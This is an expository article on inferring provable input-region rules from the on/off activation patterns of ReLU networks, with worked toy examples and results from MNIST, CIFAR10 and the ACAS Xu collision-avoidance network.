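# Inferring properties of input regions from the activation patterns of neurons

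## ReLU networks, activation patterns and proofs about them

An activation pattern is a record of which neurons in a neural network are on and which are off while the network processes an input. Such records suit networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type of artificial neuron, because each ReLU has exactly two states. Many inputs can share a pattern, and sometimes the network assigns all of them, including untested ones, to the same class. The pattern is then a rule about a whole region of possible inputs, and a computer program can prove the rule for networks of modest size.

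Interest in these rules comes from software verification. Engineers write down requirements for safety-critical programs and check the programs against them. A neural network learns from examples, usually without written requirements, and a change to an input too small for a person to notice can change its answer. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed extracting the missing requirements from the network itself. They ran a network on many inputs, looked for on/off patterns that accompanied a given output, and passed the promising ones to a prover. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, pursued the more ambitious goal of finding a single pattern per class, spanning several layers, that most images of the class share and that a prover can still handle.

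### Neurons that are on or off

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) takes the outputs v₁, …, vₚ of the layer before it and forms a weighted sum

z = w₁v₁ + … + wₚvₚ + b,

where the weights w and the bias b are constants fixed by training. A ReLU neuron then outputs max(0, z). It is on when z is greater than 0, and passes z along unchanged; otherwise it is off and passes along 0. The last layer computes one more weighted sum for each class, without a ReLU. These sums are the scores, and the network's prediction is normally the class with the highest one.

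Gopinath and colleagues use a toy network to illustrate this. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two output scores and no biases:

- a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and a₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- b₁ = max(0, 0.5a₁ − 0.2a₂) and b₂ = max(0, −0.5a₁ + 0.1a₂)
- y₁ = b₁ − b₂ and y₂ = b₂ − b₁

On the input (1, −1), the first hidden layer outputs a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0, the second outputs b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, and the scores are 1 and −1, so the network predicts class 1. Neurons a₁ and b₁ are on, and a₂ and b₂ are off. This complete list of states is the input's activation signature.

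A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable signatures, which is 16 for the toy network and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network of 300 neurons. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, point out that realistic image networks can have tens of thousands of neurons. Some conceivable signatures never occur. In the toy network, b₁ is on only if a₁ exceeds 0.4a₂, and b₂ is on only if a₁ is below 0.2a₂, so no input turns on both. Such exclusions shorten the list, but a real network still has too many signatures to go through one at a time.

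An activation pattern avoids the enumeration by constraining only some of the neurons. Each neuron is on, off or free, and an input follows the pattern if every constrained neuron takes the prescribed state. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, write the three options as 1, 0 and \*, so in a four-neuron network ⟨1, 0, \*, \*⟩ requires the first neuron to be on and the second to be off, and leaves the others free. Constraining more neurons makes a pattern tighter, so fewer inputs follow it, and freeing neurons makes it wider. The signature of an input constrains every neuron, so it is as tight as a pattern can be. Every input follows the pattern that leaves all neurons free.

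Two forms of pattern come up often. A layer pattern constrains neurons in only one hidden layer, as {b₁ on, b₂ off} does in the toy network. If a closed pattern constrains a neuron, it also constrains every neuron that feeds into it. The pattern {b₁ on, b₂ off} is not closed, because it leaves a₁ and a₂ free. A pattern's form affects the shape of the region it describes.

The two research groups use different words for much of this.

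| Term | Gopinath and colleagues, 2019 | Geng and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern | Decision pattern | Neural activation pattern (NAP) |
| On, off | On, off | Activated, deactivated |
| Free neuron | "Don't care" | Left out of the pattern, or \* |
| Activation signature | Activation signature | The NAP extracted from one input |
| Closed pattern | ≺-closed pattern | No separate name |
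| Proved rule for a class | Input property (closed pattern) or layer property | NAP robustness property |

### From a pattern to a rule

Write σ(x) for the statement that input x follows the pattern σ, F(x) for the network's output, and P for the property that the output ought to have. The rule is then

for all x: if σ(x), then P(F(x)).

P is the postcondition. In most of the work on activation patterns it states that one given class scores higher than all the others.

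The toy network is small enough to prove a rule about it by hand. One such rule has the pattern {b₁ on, b₂ off} and the postcondition "class 1 wins". Under this pattern b₁ is positive and b₂ is 0, so y₁ equals b₁ and y₂ equals −b₁, which makes y₁ larger. This proves the rule for all of the infinitely many inputs that follow the pattern. The pattern {a₁ on} looks wider, but it does not guarantee that class 1 wins. The input (4, 3) gives a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 7, hence b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 0.2, so class 2 wins. Requiring a₂ to be off as well makes the rule hold, since b₁ then equals 0.5a₁, which is positive, and b₂ is 0.

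Gopinath and colleagues compare patterns with the path constraints of program analysis. A program with if-statements can send different inputs down different paths, and the path constraint (or path condition) is the list of tests that an input has to pass to take a particular path. Pasareanu points out in *SafeDNN*, a set of NASA slides, that a ReLU is itself an if-statement, which returns z if z is greater than 0 and returns 0 otherwise. A signature therefore corresponds to one complete path through the network, and all inputs with that signature undergo the same multiplications and additions. A pattern with free neurons corresponds to a set of paths. The comparison is limited because the programs that researchers had analysed in this way tended to be small but contained loops, arrays and pointers, whereas a feed-forward network is massive but has a much simpler structure.

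A rule of this kind describes what the network outputs, even where that output is wrong. If a network assigns the wrong class to an entire region, a rule that predicts that class there can still be true. Gopinath and colleagues used this to study errors. They started from a handwritten 1 that their network classified as a 2, and computed a box of other images that the network misclassifies in the same way.

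### What a solver returns

Proofs by hand are infeasible beyond a few neurons, so a program called a solver is used instead. It searches for a counterexample to the rule, which is an input that follows σ but violates P. The search can end in three ways.

If the solver finds such an input, it returns SAT (satisfiable) along with the input, which is a counterexample showing that the rule is false. If the solver establishes that no such input exists, it returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable), and the rule is proved for every input that follows the pattern. If the solver does neither within the time allowed, it times out, and the rule remains a candidate that has been neither proved nor disproved.

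*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) is a tool that automates the 2019 method. To prove a class postcondition, meaning that a pattern implies class c, it runs one solver query for each other class. Each query checks whether some input following the pattern gives that class a higher score than c. With ten digits this takes nine queries, and the rule is proved only if all nine return UNSAT. If only six do, the pattern provably excludes confusion with those six digits, but confusion with the other three is either possible or not yet ruled out.

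The most relevant solvers here are Reluplex, which Gopinath and colleagues used in 2019, and its successor Marabou, which Geng and colleagues used. Both treat the network as a system of linear equations plus one either/or condition per ReLU. Geng and colleagues describe Marabou as complete, unlike faster verifiers that replace each ReLU with a linear approximation and may fail to verify a true statement. For a complete solver, each ReLU whose state is undetermined can double the number of cases to check. Duong and colleagues note that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A study's results therefore depend on its time limit. Geng and colleagues gave Marabou 10 minutes per query for digits and 30 minutes for photographs, while some of the aircraft proofs that Gopinath and colleagues attempted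 reached a 12-hour limit.

### Robustness in an L∞ ball

Most research on network verification checks a statement of the same if-then form but with a different condition on the input. It starts from a reference input x₀ that the network classifies as c, such as one image from a dataset, and considers all inputs that lie close to it. The usual measure of closeness is the L∞ distance, the largest difference in any single coordinate. The L∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ contains every x for which

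|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all coordinates i.

The ball has the shape of a box. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if it assigns class c to every input in the ball. If it assigns another class to an input in the ball, that input is an adversarial example.

For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.05 lets every pixel change at once by up to a twentieth of the full range. That was the largest radius used for handwritten digits in the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers. A proof at this radius doesn't cover a new image of the same digit unless the image is nearly a copy of the reference. Geng and colleagues describe a handwritten 1 in the test set whose closest training image is at distance 0.5294, while an adversarial example that the network classifies as an 8 lies only 0.2 from that training image. A ball around the training image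 that is large enough to include the test image therefore can't be proved robust. Geng and colleagues turned to activation patterns because two images that are far apart pixel by pixel may still activate many of the same neurons. A solver can also combine the two conditions and check the inputs that lie in a given ball and follow a given pattern.

### MNIST, CIFAR10 and ACAS Xu

Most of the experiments use three test cases. MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image consists of 784 grey values and belongs to one of ten classes, 0 to 9. Gopinath and colleagues chose a deliberately simple MNIST network for their proofs, with 10 layers of 10 ReLUs each. Geng and colleagues used two larger MNIST networks from the 2021 competition, with 4 and 6 layers of 256 neurons each.

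CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs, also in ten classes, with 3,072 numbers per image. The network that Geng and colleagues tested on it has 2,568 ReLUs and is convolutional, meaning that some of its layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

Unlike both of these, ACAS Xu has few inputs, each with a physical meaning. It is the unmanned-aircraft version of a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. Its inputs are the distance to an intruding aircraft, the intruder's bearing and heading relative to the drone, the two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. From these it selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The agency explored an implementation with 45 separate networks. Gopinath and colleagues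 analysed one with 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, the 300 neurons mentioned above, and had 384,221 labelled inputs to run through it. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score, so the postcondition for an advisory is that its score is lower than the other four. Engineers can read a proved rule about ACAS Xu as a statement about distances, angles and speeds, whereas a rule about 784 pixels rarely has such a physical interpretation.

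### Support, precision and recall

A true rule can be useless, for instance if only one known input follows its pattern. Three measures are used to evaluate a pattern on a dataset. Support is the number of inputs in the dataset that follow the pattern. Gopinath and colleagues define it more generally as the probability that an input follows the pattern, which can be estimated from that count. Precision is the share of inputs, among those that follow the pattern, for which the postcondition holds. Recall is the share of a class's inputs that follow the pattern mined for that class.

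Gopinath and colleagues run five inputs through the toy network. The inputs (0, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −1) receive class 1, and (0, 1) and (4, 3) do not. Four of the five, including all three in class 1, follow the pattern {a₁ on}, so it has a support of 4, a precision of 75% and a recall of 100%. The tighter pattern {a₁ on, a₂ off} has a support of 2 and a precision of 100%, but its recall drops to two thirds because (1, 0) turns a₂ on.

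Geng and colleagues' results on the full MNIST test set show the same trade-off between recall and precision. Of the 980 zeros, 967 follow one pattern mined for that digit, as do 20 images of other digits, giving a recall of 98.7% and a precision of 98.0%. A tighter pattern for zero includes only one image of another digit, but it covers only 775 of the zeros, or 79%.

High precision on data does not prove a rule. One rule in *Prophecy*, for handwritten 2s, held for all 917 training images that followed its pattern, but for only 94.66% of the held-out images that did. For networks too large for a solver, Gopinath and colleagues suggested in 2019 settling for a weaker, probabilistic statement that among inputs that follow σ, the expected share that satisfies P is at least a chosen threshold τ.

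## The set of inputs that a pattern describes

A proved rule holds for every input that follows its pattern, so how useful the rule is depends on what that set of inputs looks like. For a closed pattern, the set is a convex polyhedron, the counterpart of a polygon in any number of dimensions. For a layer pattern, it is a union of such polyhedra, which can be much larger than any one of them and can consist of separate pieces.

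### Why closed patterns are convex

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Consider a neuron in the first hidden layer with weighted sum z = w·x + b, where w·x is short for w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The inputs with z = 0 form a flat boundary, which is a line if the network has two inputs, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane in general. The neuron is on for every input on one side, and off on the other side and on the boundary. Both sets are convex, because z changes at a constant rate along a segment and so stays between its values at the two ends. If a pattern constrains several first-layer neurons, the inputs that match it are those on the required side of every neuron's boundary. This set is also convex, because an intersection of convex sets is convex.

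In deeper layers the boundaries are no longer flat, because a second-layer neuron adds up the outputs of first-layer neurons, and each of those has a kink where it switches between on and off. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) calls these boundaries bent hyperplanes. It shows that, apart from exceptional choices of weights, such a boundary is flat except where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

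A closed pattern holds the relevant earlier neurons in one state, and Gopinath and colleagues used this in 2019 to prove a theorem. For every closed pattern σ, the inputs that follow σ form a convex set, and they are exactly the inputs x that satisfy

- W·x + b > 0 for each neuron that is on in σ, and
- W·x + b ≤ 0 for each neuron that is off in σ.

The proof shows by induction over depth that every constrained neuron N outputs max(0, W·x + b) on all inputs x that follow σ. The constants W and b are specific to N and are derived from the network's weights and biases.

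1. In the first hidden layer, this is the definition of a ReLU neuron.
2. A neuron N in a later layer outputs max(0, w₁N₁(x) + … + wₚNₚ(x) + b), where N₁, …, Nₚ are the neurons that feed directly into it. Because σ is closed, it constrains all of them.
3. If Nᵢ is off in σ, then Nᵢ(x) is 0 and its term disappears. If Nᵢ is on, then Nᵢ(x) is positive, and by the result for the previous layer it equals Wᵢ·x + bᵢ, with no maximum left to take.
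4. The sum inside N's own maximum is now a combination of linear expressions in x, which simplifies to a single expression W·x + b.

Every constrained neuron therefore adds one linear inequality. The proof uses closedness only in step 2. If a neuron feeding N were unconstrained, it could be on for some inputs and off for others, and then no single W and b would describe N on all of them.

Hanin and Rolnick prove convexity for complete signatures by a similar induction. Their proof covers every activation function made of straight pieces, including the "leaky" ReLU, which outputs a small multiple of z when z is negative. Convexity is also useful in practice because linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear inequalities, can search a convex polyhedron efficiently even in hundreds of dimensions.

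### The regions of the toy network

The toy network from the previous section has only two inputs, so its regions can be drawn in the plane. The closed pattern {a₁ on, a₂ off} requires x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The boundaries are diagonals that cross at right angles, so the pattern covers a quarter of the plane, the wedge around the direction (0, −1). As the previous section showed, class 1 has the higher score everywhere in this wedge. Since a₁ equals x₁ − x₂ there, the scores are y₁ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = −0.5(x₁ − x₂).

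The same substitution works for every other combination of states. Six of the 16 conceivable signatures occur. Because the network has no biases, multiplying an input by a positive number leaves every neuron in the same state, so each of these signatures covers a wedge with its tip at (0, 0). In the table, y₂ is always −y₁.

| States of a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | Inputs | Angle | y₁ | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
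| on, off, on, off | x₂ < x₁ ≤ −x₂ | 90° | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | Class 1 |
| on, on, on, off | −x₁ < x₂ < (3/7)x₁ | 68.2° | 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ | Class 1 |
| on, on, off, off | (3/7)x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ (2/3)x₁, with x₁ > 0 | 10.5° | 0 | Tie |
| on, on, off, on | (2/3)x₁ < x₂ < x₁ | 11.3° | 0.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ | Class 2 |
| off, on, off, on | −x₂ < x₁ ≤ x₂ | 90° | −0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ | Class 2 |
| off, off, off, off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ ≤ −x₂ | 90° | 0 | Tie |

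Both scores are 0 over an angle of about 100 degrees, or 28% of the plane. For example, the input (2, 1) gives a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 3, and both b₁ and b₂ are off. These ties make the exact wording of the postcondition important. The pattern {b₂ off} covers 72% of the plane and guarantees y₁ ≥ y₂, since y₁ − y₂ then equals 2b₁. It does not guarantee y₁ > y₂, because it includes all the ties. Gopinath and colleagues' solver queries in *Prophecy* look only for strictly higher scores, so they would not count an exact tie as a counterexample.

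### A rule from a single input

In the toy network every signature determines which class wins, but this isn't true in general. Within the region of one signature the scores are linear functions of the input, and the line where two scores are equal can cross the region. This happens in the toy network if the first output gets a bias of −1, so that y₁ = b₁ − b₂ − 1. The inputs (1, −1) and (0, −0.5) both have the signature in the first row of the table. The scores for (1, −1) are now 0 and −1, so class 1 wins. The scores for (0, −0.5) are −0.75 and −0.25, so class 2 wins.

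Adding the postcondition to the signature solves the problem. Within this region, the altered network ranks class 1 above class 2 exactly when x₁ − x₂ > 1. The signature and this inequality together form a valid rule, whose region is the old wedge minus a strip along one edge.

Gopinath and colleagues state the general result as a proposition. Let X be any input whose output satisfies the postcondition P, and let σ_X be its signature. Every signature is closed, so the theorem applies, and the whole network reduces to F(x) = W·x + b on the region of σ_X. So the condition "x follows σ_X and P(W·x + b) holds" implies P(F(x)). The set of inputs that meet this condition is convex if P is convex, meaning that the outputs satisfying P form a convex set. The postcondition "class c scores highest" is convex because it is a list of linear inequalities, one for each other class.

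So every input whose output satisfies the postcondition lies in the convex region of at least one valid rule, and finding that rule doesn't require a solver. But Gopinath and colleagues note that perhaps only X and a few very similar inputs have that signature. They start from the signature and drop constraints, using a solver to check that the postcondition still follows.

### Layer patterns as unions of regions

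The toy network has a rule that is simpler than {a₁ on, a₂ off} and also covers more inputs. Its pattern is {b₁ on}. No input turns on both b₁ and b₂, so this is the hand-proved rule for {b₁ on, b₂ off} without its redundant constraint. The pattern isn't closed, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. It does apply once each possible state of a₁ and a₂ gets a separate case:

- With a₁ on and a₂ off, b₁ is always on. This is the quarter-plane from before.
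- With both on, b₁ is on if 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ > 0. This adds the neighbouring wedge of 68.2 degrees.
- With a₁ off, b₁ receives −0.2a₂, which is never positive, whatever the state of a₂. These two cases are empty.

The two wedges together span about 158 degrees, or 44% of any disc centred on (0, 0), compared with 25% for {a₁ on, a₂ off}. The pattern with one constraint in the second layer therefore covers more of the disc than the pattern with two constraints in the first. It also includes the input (1, 0), which {a₁ on, a₂ off} excludes, so its recall on the five example inputs is 100%.

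Gopinath and colleagues prove that every layer pattern splits up in this way. If k neurons feed into the constrained ones, directly or through other layers, they have 2ᵏ possible combinations of states. Adding any one combination to the layer pattern gives a closed pattern, which describes a convex polyhedron that may be empty. Every input that follows the layer pattern falls into exactly one of these polyhedra, so the layer pattern describes their union. If the layer pattern implies the postcondition, so does each of the closed patterns.

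The 158-degree wedge is convex, but unions generally aren't. The layer pattern {b₁ off, b₂ off} describes the ties, which the table shows as two wedges that meet only at (0, 0). The inputs (−2, 0) and (2, 1) both follow this pattern, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0.5), turns b₂ on and belongs to class 2. A layer pattern is guaranteed to be convex only in the space of values at its own layer, where each constraint concerns a single coordinate.

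In a real network the number of pieces is enormous. For the ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues found a pattern in the fifth hidden layer for the advisory "clear of conflict", with a support of 109,417 inputs. The 200 neurons in the first four layers have 2²⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of states, or about 10⁶⁰. Gopinath and colleagues used only the combinations that occurred in their data. From 5,532 of the supporting inputs they obtained 3,600 closed patterns, all of which they proved.

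Layer patterns are appealing because they may group inputs by features that the network has extracted, and not only by closeness in the raw input. Gopinath and colleagues give some visual evidence of this from MNIST. They drew images from the regions of several closed patterns belonging to the same layer pattern. Images from one closed pattern looked alike, while the layer pattern as a whole contained the same digit in different handwriting styles. However, they started from only five randomly chosen images per layer pattern and judged the similarity by eye.

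A later layer isn't always the better choice. In the toy network, b₁ is on exactly when y₁ exceeds y₂, so the pattern {b₁ on} adds hardly anything to the statement "the network predicts class 1". Gopinath and colleagues warn that a layer too close to the output can produce such uninteresting rules, and they let the choice of layer depend on the application.

### Thresholds instead of on and off

An on/off pattern records only whether each neuron's weighted sum is above 0. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath and colleagues allow any real number V as the threshold. A pattern is a list of constraints on the neurons of one layer, each of the form "the value of neuron N is at least V" or "at most V". If the list contains both kinds of constraint for a neuron, they confine its value to an interval. In the layer's value space, which has one axis per neuron, the pattern describes a box with sides parallel to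 the axes. The box extends to infinity in any direction where a neuron's value has no bound.

The result is again a union of convex regions in the input space. Once the states of all earlier neurons are fixed, the weighted sum of N is a linear function of the input, so a threshold on it adds one more linear inequality. The only change from the on/off case is that the flat boundary shifts parallel to itself.

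In the toy network, thresholds can separate narrow wins from clear ones that share an on/off pattern, since each on/off pattern covers entire wedges. For example, (0.001, −0.001) and (1, −1) have the same signature, but only the second satisfies the threshold pattern "b₁ is at least 0.5". This pattern cuts off the tip of the 158-degree wedge, leaving the inputs for which x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 in one part and 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ ≥ 0.5 in the other. Since y₁ − y₂ equals 2b₁, it supports the stronger postcondition that class 1 wins by at least 1 point.

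Gopinath and colleagues give an example from a small convolutional MNIST network, a rule for the digit 5 that consists of twelve thresholds on the ten neurons of the last layer. It requires the value of neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit for each of the other nine. The rule has a support of 4,332 training images, and on held-out images it has a recall of 78.18% and a precision of 100%. The on/off rule for 2s mentioned earlier, which uses the layer before, has a recall of only 18.44% on held-out images. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thresholds, because the two rules concern different digits and different layers. The last layer has one neuron per digit, so the rule for 5 comes close to simply requiring a high score for 5.

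Some thresholds in *Prophecy* are negative, such as −1.43, which shows that the tool can use a layer's values before the ReLU. A negative threshold would be pointless on the ReLU's output, which is never below 0.

### How many signatures occur

The toy network uses 6 of its 16 conceivable signatures, and larger networks with few inputs use a far smaller fraction. Hanin and Rolnick proved that in a network with random weights the average number of signatures per unit volume of input space is at most

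(T × number of neurons)ⁿ / n!,

where n is the number of inputs, and T is a constant that depends on how steeply the neurons respond to the input and how concentrated their biases are. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single input moving along a line. The signature changes only when some neuron switches, and one neuron can cause many changes only if its weighted sum crosses 0 again and again. With random weights and biases that is unlikely, so each neuron contributes a small number of switches, and the total is roughly the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick expect the total over the whole input space to be about the same expression without T. For 300 neurons and the five quantities in the ACAS Xu rules of Gopinath and colleagues (distance, two angles and two speeds), this comes to about 2 × 10¹⁰, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable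 signatures.

Trained networks don't have random weights, and nothing guarantees that T stays small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted the regions in trained networks. In a network of three layers with 32 neurons each, trained on MNIST, they found about 96 regions along lines through the input space, or one per neuron, as predicted. They then trained such networks to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task that benefits from many regions. The number of regions rose from the predicted 96²/2 = 4,608 by only a small constant factor, so it stayed far below the 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) conceivable signatures.

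This is less helpful for images than it seems. If a network has no more neurons than inputs, the bound is 2 to the number of neurons, which excludes nothing. This is true of the MNIST network on which Gopinath and colleagues ran their proofs, which has 100 ReLUs and 784 inputs. The counts on MNIST cover only lines and planes through the input space, and the count in all 784 dimensions could be vastly larger.

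Later work has sharpened the results for networks with one input. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proves that the expected number of regions in an extremely wide random network with one input equals, to leading order, the number of neurons. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) derives explicit formulas for the same one-input setting. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman prove that counting a given network's regions exactly is intractable in general, even with a single hidden layer. They also point out that researchers use conflicting definitions of a region. The toy network, for example, has six signatures but only five different formulas for the scores, because the scores are 0 in both tie regions.

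The number of regions near real data may matter more for activation patterns than the total number. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, discuss experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions near the training data dropped sharply late in training, while the network became more robust to adversarial examples. They also saw the drop in similar experiments of their own. Fewer regions near the data would mean that the signature of a typical training input covers more space. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that many regions in trained networks are locally redundant, meaning that the network computes similar linear functions on them. This redundancy would help explain why a pattern can leave many neurons free and still imply a single class.

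A region can also have far fewer sides than its signature has inequalities. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that the regions of a fully connected network with d inputs have on average at most 2d flat sides, however many neurons the network has. With five inputs and 300 neurons, a signature supplies 300 inequalities, but on average at most ten of them form sides of the region. This average weights all regions equally, and in the paper's experiments the regions that contained data tended to have more neighbours, and therefore more sides, than the others. The inequalities that don't form sides are redundant for describing that region, but freeing the corresponding neurons in the pattern can still let in inputs from other regions, because the later neurons follow different formulas there.

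## Finding candidate patterns in data

Each neuron in a layer pattern can be on, off or free, so a layer of 50 neurons has 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible patterns. That is far too many to check one by one with a solver, so researchers first look for candidates in a dataset, a step they call mining.

Most of the results on activation patterns come from two mining methods. Gopinath and colleagues fitted decision trees to the neurons of one layer and obtained many patterns per class. Geng and colleagues counted how often each neuron is on for the images of a class, which gave them a single pattern per class, spanning all layers.

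### Decision trees over one layer

A decision tree sorts inputs by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Here each question is about one neuron, such as "is a₁ on?", and the answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which has a label. The questions and answers from the root (the first question) to a leaf define an activation pattern.

The 2019 method, which the *Prophecy* tool now automates, has five steps:

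1. Choose a layer, run the network on every input in the dataset, and record the state or the numerical value of each neuron in that layer.
2. Label each input according to whether the network's output satisfies the postcondition.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label from the recorded neurons. The learning algorithm starts with all inputs in one group, splits the group by the neuron that best separates the labels, and repeats this within each part.
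4. Write down the pattern for each path that ends in a pure leaf, meaning a leaf whose inputs all have the same label. Discard the other paths.
5. Rank the patterns by support.

If the postcondition is that the network predicts a certain class, step 2 can use the predicted class as the label, so that one tree supplies patterns for every class. Gopinath and colleagues also let users of *Prophecy* label inputs by whether the network's answer was correct, or supply their own labels. For a model that estimates the noise of an aircraft wing section, they labelled each input by whether the estimate came within 0.192 of the true value.

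Using a tree saves computation because it needs no solver until the candidates are ready, and a single check may then be enough for each one. The alternative, which starts from one input's signature and drops constraints, calls a solver at every step.

Every input ends up in exactly one leaf, so the patterns from one tree never overlap. Every pattern also constrains the neuron at the root, whether or not the rule needs that constraint.

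### A tree for the toy network

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate the method on the first hidden layer of the toy network, using the five example inputs from the first section and the postcondition "class 1 wins".

| Input | a₁ | a₂ | Class 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | true |
| (1, 0) | on | on | true |
| (0, 1) | off | on | false |
| (4, 3) | on | on | false |
| (1, −1) | on | off | true |

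Suppose the tree splits on a₁ first. The only input with a₁ off is (0, 1), which forms a pure leaf labelled false. The other four inputs have mixed labels, so the tree splits them on a₂. The inputs with a₂ off, (0, −1) and (1, −1), are both true. Of the inputs with a₂ on, (1, 0) and (4, 3), one is true and one is false. No further split can separate these two, because they have the same states in this layer, so the method discards their leaf. The only remaining pattern for "true" is {a₁ on, a₂ off}, with a support of 2. Gopinath and colleagues report this pattern, which is the valid rule from the previous sections.

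A standard learning algorithm would actually ask about a₂ first. One common measure of how mixed a group is, and the default in the scikit-learn library that *Prophecy* uses, is Gini impurity. For a group in which a share p of the inputs is true, it equals 2p(1 − p), the chance that two random draws from the group have different labels. The algorithm chooses the question that leaves the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size:

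- Before any question: 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48
- After asking about a₁: 4/5 × 0.375 + 1/5 × 0 = 0.30
- After asking about a₂: 3/5 × 0.444 + 2/5 × 0 = 0.27

The tree therefore splits on a₂ first. Both inputs with a₂ off are labelled true, so that leaf is already pure and the mined pattern is {a₂ off}. Its support is also 2 and its precision on the data is also 100%, but the rule is false. The input (−1, 0) turns off all four neurons, so both scores are 0 and class 1 does not win. None of the five inputs comes from that quarter of the plane, so nothing in the data led the tree to exclude it. Adding (−1, 0) to the dataset with the label false makes a₁ the better first split (0.25 against 0.44), and the tree then returns {a₁ on, a₂ off}.

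The choice of layer also matters. In the second hidden layer, b₁ is on for all three true inputs and off for both false ones, so its state alone separates the two groups. The state of b₂ does too, since b₂ is off for exactly those of these inputs where b₁ is on. The algorithm has no basis for preferring {b₁ on}, which is a valid rule, over {b₂ off}, which wrongly includes ties.

A tree can also use neurons' values instead of their states. Each test then compares a value with a threshold, such as whether neuron 5 is above 2,202.6, and the learning algorithm chooses both the neuron and the threshold. A path may test the same neuron twice with different thresholds, which produces the intervals described in the previous section. A layer of 50 neurons allows only 50 on/off tests, but with 1,000 inputs it can allow almost 50,000 threshold tests, because a threshold can lie between any two neighbouring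 values of a neuron. This extra freedom helps the tree fit real structure in the network, but also chance patterns in the data.

### Tree rules for aircraft advisories

For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues fitted a tree to the on/off states of each hidden layer, using all 384,221 inputs. This took 45 seconds per layer on average, or 4.5 minutes in total. They list the results for five layers and five advisories. Each of these 25 combinations has between 734 and 3,923 patterns, and together they have almost 45,000. The second hidden layer is typical:

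| Advisory | Patterns | Inputs covered | Largest support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 1,924 | 219,149 | 51,709 |
| Weak left | 734 | 4,960 | 497 |
| Weak right | 819 | 4,460 | 571 |
| Strong left | 1,746 | 14,487 | 1,262 |
| Strong right | 1,640 | 14,571 | 1,410 |

These patterns cover 67% of the dataset. In the other layers with usable totals the share ranges from 65% to 80%, and the remaining inputs presumably ended in impure leaves. (The printed total for "clear of conflict" in the fifth layer, 2,237,734 inputs, must be a misprint. It is almost six times the size of the dataset, and each input reaches only one leaf.)

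Support varies widely between patterns. One of the 1,924 patterns for "clear of conflict" covers almost a quarter of the inputs that those patterns cover together. The patterns for the turning advisories cover fewer than ten inputs each on average. In the first hidden layer, "weak right" has 1,123 patterns for 3,611 inputs, or about three inputs per pattern. A pattern this narrow is closer to a record of individual cases than to a general rule, and so few inputs are weak evidence that it holds elsewhere. Ranking by support puts such patterns last. The fifth-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" from the previous section came first in its layer's ranking.

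In the small MNIST network with ten neurons per layer, patterns mined from the later layers for the digits 0, 3, 4, 5 and 6 constrain six or seven of the ten neurons. Between 3,075 and 5,333 images satisfy each pattern (its support).

### Precision on held-out digits

Every pattern from a pure leaf has a precision of 100% on the data used to build the tree, because the method discards impure leaves. That precision therefore doesn't measure a candidate's quality, which can only be tested on inputs that were not used to build the tree. For *Prophecy*, Gopinath and colleagues published figures on both kinds of data for three rules, including the rules for 2s and 5s mentioned earlier. All three come from a convolutional MNIST network whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons.

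| What the rule predicts | Conditions | Training support | Training recall | Held-out precision | Held-out recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correctly classified 2 | 15 on/off states, 32-neuron layer | 917 | 15.66% | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| A correctly classified 5 | 12 thresholds, 10-neuron layer | 4,332 | 80.86% | 100% | 78.18% |
| A misclassified image | 7 thresholds, 32-neuron layer | 54 | 50.29% | 80% | 30% |

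The rules for 2 and 5 have about the same recall on new images as on the training images, so the patterns generalize beyond the training set. The rule for 5 is also just as precise on new images, but about one in 19 of the new images that follow the pattern for 2 is an exception to the rule.

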